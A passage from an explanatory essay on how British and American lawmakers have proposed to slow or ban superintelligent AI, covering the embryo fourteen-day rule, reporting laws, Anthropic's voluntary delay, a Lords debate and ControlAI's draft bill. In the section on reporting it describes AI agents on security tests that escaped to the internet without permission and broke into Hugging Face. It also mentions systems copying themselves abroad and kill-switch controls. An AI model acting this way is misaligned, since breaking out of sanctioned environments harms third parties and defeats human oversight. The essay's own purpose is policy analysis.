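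A trigger can also come too late. Suppose a test would normally detect an ability two years before it became dangerous. If AI research sped up tenfold, those two years of progress would take about ten weeks, which may be less time than inspectors need to write their report. Triggers for a fast takeoff therefore have to come early, when the danger is least obvious, and some of them will be false alarms. The response also has to be ready in advance, because a trigger that calls for inspectors is useless if nobody has trained any.

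People can also fail to end a pause. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. A single international body that controlled the launch might postpone it every year. A pause that expired on a fixed date unless governments renewed it would reduce that danger, though it would also give an impatient developer a date to wait for.

### The fourteen-day rule

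Britain has set a limit like this before. In 1984, six years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a ban on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than fourteen days. Clinics then usually kept embryos for only about two days before transferring them to the womb, so the limit restricted researchers very little. Parliament made the limit law in 1990.

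The committee set a limit of fourteen days without needing to predict when anyone would reach it. It chose a point just before the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis. By then, an embryo can usually no longer split into twins. People who disagreed deeply about the moral status of embryos could still agree on whether one had passed fourteen days. Research below the limit went ahead under licence. Teams in Britain and the United States first reported growing embryos for twelve or thirteen days in 2016, and they stopped because of the rule, which was by then more than thirty years old.

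This is good evidence that a country can settle a rule before the technology arrives, and that doing so need not stop useful research. But the comparison with AI fails in several ways. Days are easy to count, while there is no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to being dangerous. An AI system just below a threshold may also help its developer cross it, whereas one embryo doesn't help scientists grow the next one faster. There was little money to be made by growing embryos past fourteen days. And a foreign laboratory that broke the fourteen-day rule would have appalled many people in Britain but endangered nobody there, whereas a superintelligence built abroad could threaten everyone.

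Early rules can also fit the wrong technology. Hanson makes this objection to Russell's proposals in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, writing that we are very far from knowing "even the rough outlines" of such distant systems. A law written in 2010 for programs that edit their own code might have missed language models. Narayanan and Kapoor add that rules can set categories too early. A law that labels all AI in insurance high-risk applies the same rules to a program that reads scanned forms as to one that rejects claims.

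The embryo rule eventually ran into this difficulty too. Scientists can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resemble early embryos, and the law's definition of an embryo doesn't clearly cover them. The science moved slowly enough that regulators had decades to notice the gap, but with AI they might have to rewrite the definition during a takeoff.

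## Measures proposed and taken

Parliament has set no limit on AI like the one it set on embryo research. Scientists, lawmakers and companies have proposed or taken measures ranging from a public warning to life imprisonment for building a superintelligence. Each depends to some extent on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive or how fast it will improve afterwards.

### The mathematicians' letter

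In September 2026, mathematicians wrote to the Royal Society asking it to declare an emergency, which would have restricted nobody. Green (2026) gave the reasons in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, published on fellow mathematician Terence Tao's blog. Green argued that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is improving, in response to people who often dismiss warnings about it as hype from the companies that sell it. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, addressed to the society's president, the signatories declare that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had collaborated with the industry.

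The appeal is based on recent experience and does not depend on predicting a date. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that the signatories had watched the leading models go in three months from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research problems. The signatories have less authority on whether AI could destroy civilisation, and their letter followed warnings from AI executives of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, so their view of that danger is not wholly independent of the companies.

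Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. On 29 October, about 300 people attended a conference on mathematics in the age of AI at the society's headquarters, and 700 more joined online. Green had helped to organise it. Luckhurst thought it unclear whether the signatories had wanted a conference.

### Reporting and audits

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by finding out what happens inside AI companies. The companies use their newest systems before anyone else does, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Those systems can also do harm before they are released. In the summer of 2026, roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI was running on separate security tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Should AI be formally recognized as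 a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI did not notice for a week. A law covering only released AI systems would not have applied to this incident.

Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois acted last, and its governor signed the law on 6 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

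| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

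California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But these assessments need not include the figures that would show whether research is accelerating. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules, including California's and New York's, either don't adequately cover AI used in a company's own research or don't name the indicators to report.

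Under these proposals, companies would report the measures of automation and efficiency described earlier, explain how they decide to expand internal use of a new system, and disclose incidents involving unreleased systems. Governments could also require outside auditors to test a system before the company starts using it, or place inspectors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations.

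California defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is poorly suited to a software-driven explosion, which would need no extra computing. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strictest rules to companies whose systems are best at AI research. That ability is more closely tied to the danger, but it is harder to measure.

Reporting requirements can be justified by a weaker forecast than any other legal measure here. A reasonable chance that automated research will accelerate is enough, and people who expect progress to slow should welcome figures that might prove them right. But the timetables may be too slow. Illinois's first audits come in 2028, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. If progress became ten times as fast, five months' worth of progress at the old pace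 could happen within California's 15-day deadline.

The obvious problem is secrecy. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, saying it could help competitors, and a government office holding such figures from every company would be an attractive target for spies. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that problem, but then outside researchers couldn't check the regulator's conclusions.

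Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary agreements to test models. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the country has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. It lists ten gaps, including the absence of a duty on companies to report incidents, insufficient controls on internal use, and the government's lack of powers to halt a system's deployment.

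### Slowing down without stopping

Chan and colleagues also ask governments to consider limiting how much AI's capabilities can increase within a given period. They propose no figure, but a government might, for illustration, allow at most twice the pace at which AI was improving when it took over AI research. In the two invented cases used earlier to explain the growth equation, this limit would start to slow progress after about 17 months if the returns to research effort were 1.5, and would never do so if they were 0.75. People who doubt that an explosion will happen could therefore accept such a limit without giving up much, because they expect progress to stay below it.

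A twofold limit would be hard to enforce, though. Reasonable analyses of Anthropic's test scores disagree widely about its recent speed-up, so a company accused of breaking the limit could probably find an analysis that cleared it. A company might also train a system that excelled at AI research but scored only moderately on the regulator's tests.

A government would also need a practical way to slow a company down. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work out in advance with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs, which would disrupt much less than shutting down a whole data centre. They also want governments to prepare ways to check that companies and countries are keeping to any agreed pace, and to consider requiring companies to run some research systems on networks with no outside connection.

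Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

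The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. The main reason is probably that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the training run will start later but with better methods. Other developers also have no obligation to wait.

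The estimate measures lost time but not how Anthropic uses it. If its staff spend the six weeks stopping thieves from copying the model, or fixing a fault in training that would have made it deceptive, the delay could be well worth having even though it postpones the danger by only 2 to 3 days. The delay is close to worthless if they find nothing.

The 14-day wait could slow the self-improvement loop more as the loop sped up. If a company produced a new model every six months, the wait would take up about 8% of each cycle, but if the interval shrank to six weeks, it would take up a third. However, the company could drop the rule at any time, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when progress was fastest.

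A delay of a few weeks makes sense only to someone who thinks dangerous systems are near. If they are a century away, as Hanson thinks, Anthropic is giving up some revenue for no benefit. If they are a year away, a six-week delay adds more than a tenth to the remaining time, provided it slows AI development and doesn't just rearrange the research.

### The call for a prohibition

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

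The signatories don't have to agree on when superintelligence will arrive, since banning it would do little harm if it were centuries away. It is unclear how the ban would end, because nobody has said who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Experts who differ by decades over when superintelligence will arrive may also never agree that it is safe. Someone who thinks a safe superintelligence could soon cure most diseases therefore has reason to fear that a conditional ban would become permanent.

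The House of Lords debated an international moratorium on 29 January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee said that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed the statement. Rees, who became a member of the Lords in 2005, did not speak in the debate.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the debate, wanted Britain to seek an international agreement. He pointed out that countries had agreed to reduce nuclear arms during the Cold War and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s. He also borrowed Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee. Hunt emphasised a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. But every company could make that conditional promise without any of them slowing down, so it would be useful mainly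 if a government used it to start negotiations.

Lord Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which is a better precedent for speed. Countries agreed to it during the Cold War too. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, while companies that want the power of a superintelligence have no obvious alternative to building one.

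Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He placed AI on a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, in which level one corresponds to an unskilled person and level five outperforms all humans. In his view, general-purpose AI was then at level one and the next generation of models would probably reach level two. He therefore wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and, in the meantime, a consultation on regulating nearer-term systems, including whether to compel companies to open their models to safety testing. This order makes sense if the levels arrive years apart, but in a fast takeoff AI might reach level five before the commission finished its work.

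Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda kept developing the technology. He called superintelligence "probably a winner-takes-all world". That assumes a fast takeoff, because in a slow one the runner-up would have time to catch up. It also assumes that the winner can control the system. If nobody can, as supporters of a moratorium believe, the first to build it loses along with everyone else. Markham did want heavy spending on ways to shut such systems down, and he would offer those methods to the whole world.

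His objection also did not address Hunt's proposal, which was for an international agreement rather than a British halt. Baroness Neville-Jones answered Hunt more directly. She thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct others. In the meantime, she wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits, which would put her among supporters of the mildest legal measures.

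Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, defended its policy of leaving most AI to the existing regulator for each field, such as finance or communications. She said the government was prepared to take further action but that she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation", and that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. Clement-Jones had already argued that regulating how people use AI fails once a system is more intelligent than the regulator. Both may be right, because a health regulator is useful for an AI system that reads scans but has no obvious authority over one doing AI research in a data centre.

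### The British bill

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (*UK ASI Draft Bill*). The day before, Narayan, the minister for AI, had told Parliament about the summer's incidents with AI agents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He also cited tests in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

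ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system with one devastating ability, such as breaking into military computers, might meet this definition, while a machine that could only do mathematics would not, even if it were far better than every human mathematician. The definition avoids the argument about what counts as intelligence, but a developer can't easily test whether its system could defeat an army.

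For that reason, the draft also covers what ControlAI calls precursors:

- **Computing power.** Designated suppliers would record who uses their AI chips, how much they use and, where known, for what.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving a system's ability to carry out cyber-attacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on its own.
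- **Automated AI research.** Anyone who intentionally let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy" would commit a crime.

Under the draft, an AI system has material autonomy if it helps determine the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could comply by having people approve each stage. But some of the work that Anthropic's AI already completes with only high-level supervision might well be illegal if done in Britain.

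An individual who broke the main bans could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would also order the system and its copies destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

A ban on superintelligence would require giving up little if the technology is centuries away. The ban on automated research would disrupt companies immediately, because they are already automating research, and it makes sense only if this automation could plausibly lead to an uncontrollable system before people could react. People who expect r to stay well below 1 therefore have little reason to support this second ban, while those who expect a takeoff lasting months would say that a ban on only the finished superintelligence would come too late to enforce.

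The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that it was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's main principles, for 13 November. The Commons committee's report five days later still described the UK as having no law on frontier AI.

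The government was exploring narrower action aimed at particular national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government that wanted to lead on regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. Sobel has also proposed a smaller step, set out in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It would let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. The power would restrict nobody until an emergency, but by then a dangerous system might have copied itself abroad.

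American politicians have proposed a similar bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want to pause the development of advanced AI. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Pinsent Masons thought the proposal unlikely to make much progress in a Republican-majority Congress.

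### What a ban would cost

Markham told the Lords that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium and large, visible plants. That understates how much AI now depends on enormous data centres, which al-Qaeda could not build unnoticed. But the computing needed for a fixed level of ability keeps falling. If it fell 2.5-fold a year, as it did for a model as good as GPT-2, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,000 in five years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips fairly easily, but 1,000 would fit in a small building. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce at first and might delay superintelligence for years, but no one could rely on it for centuries without increasingly intrusive inspections.

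Rivalry with China makes governments reluctant to act first. The Commons committee notes that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. If China's leading companies were about that far behind America's, a six-week pause by America alone would use up roughly a third of the lead, and a year-long pause would more than use it up. A pause could also slow the companies behind somewhat, because they may learn from the leader's products, but that wouldn't reassure military planners who had to prepare for the worst. This rivalry explains why both Hunt and Sobel want an agreement between countries, and why Sobel wants Britain to make AI safety part of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

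A ban would also delay benefits. The Commons committee quotes estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. Lord Patel, who also opposed a moratorium, told the Lords that AI had worked out how proteins fold and that medicine now needed to learn how they cause or prevent disease. A ban on superintelligence would still allow much of this, because a program that predicts the shape of proteins can't defeat an army. The ban on automated AI research, which under ControlAI's draft would apply even to work with a good purpose, would do more damage because it would slow the improvement of useful systems as well as dangerous ones.

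Powers to slow AI could also be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. The British draft would let ministers add to the list of restricted technologies, with Parliament's approval, and decide which precautions developers must take. Ministers would have to give Parliament their evidence and review it at least every six months. The main bans would also bind the Crown, so the British government could not lawfully build superintelligence in secret. These safeguards would apply only in Britain. A foreign government could stop its private companies and still continue the work in a military laboratory.
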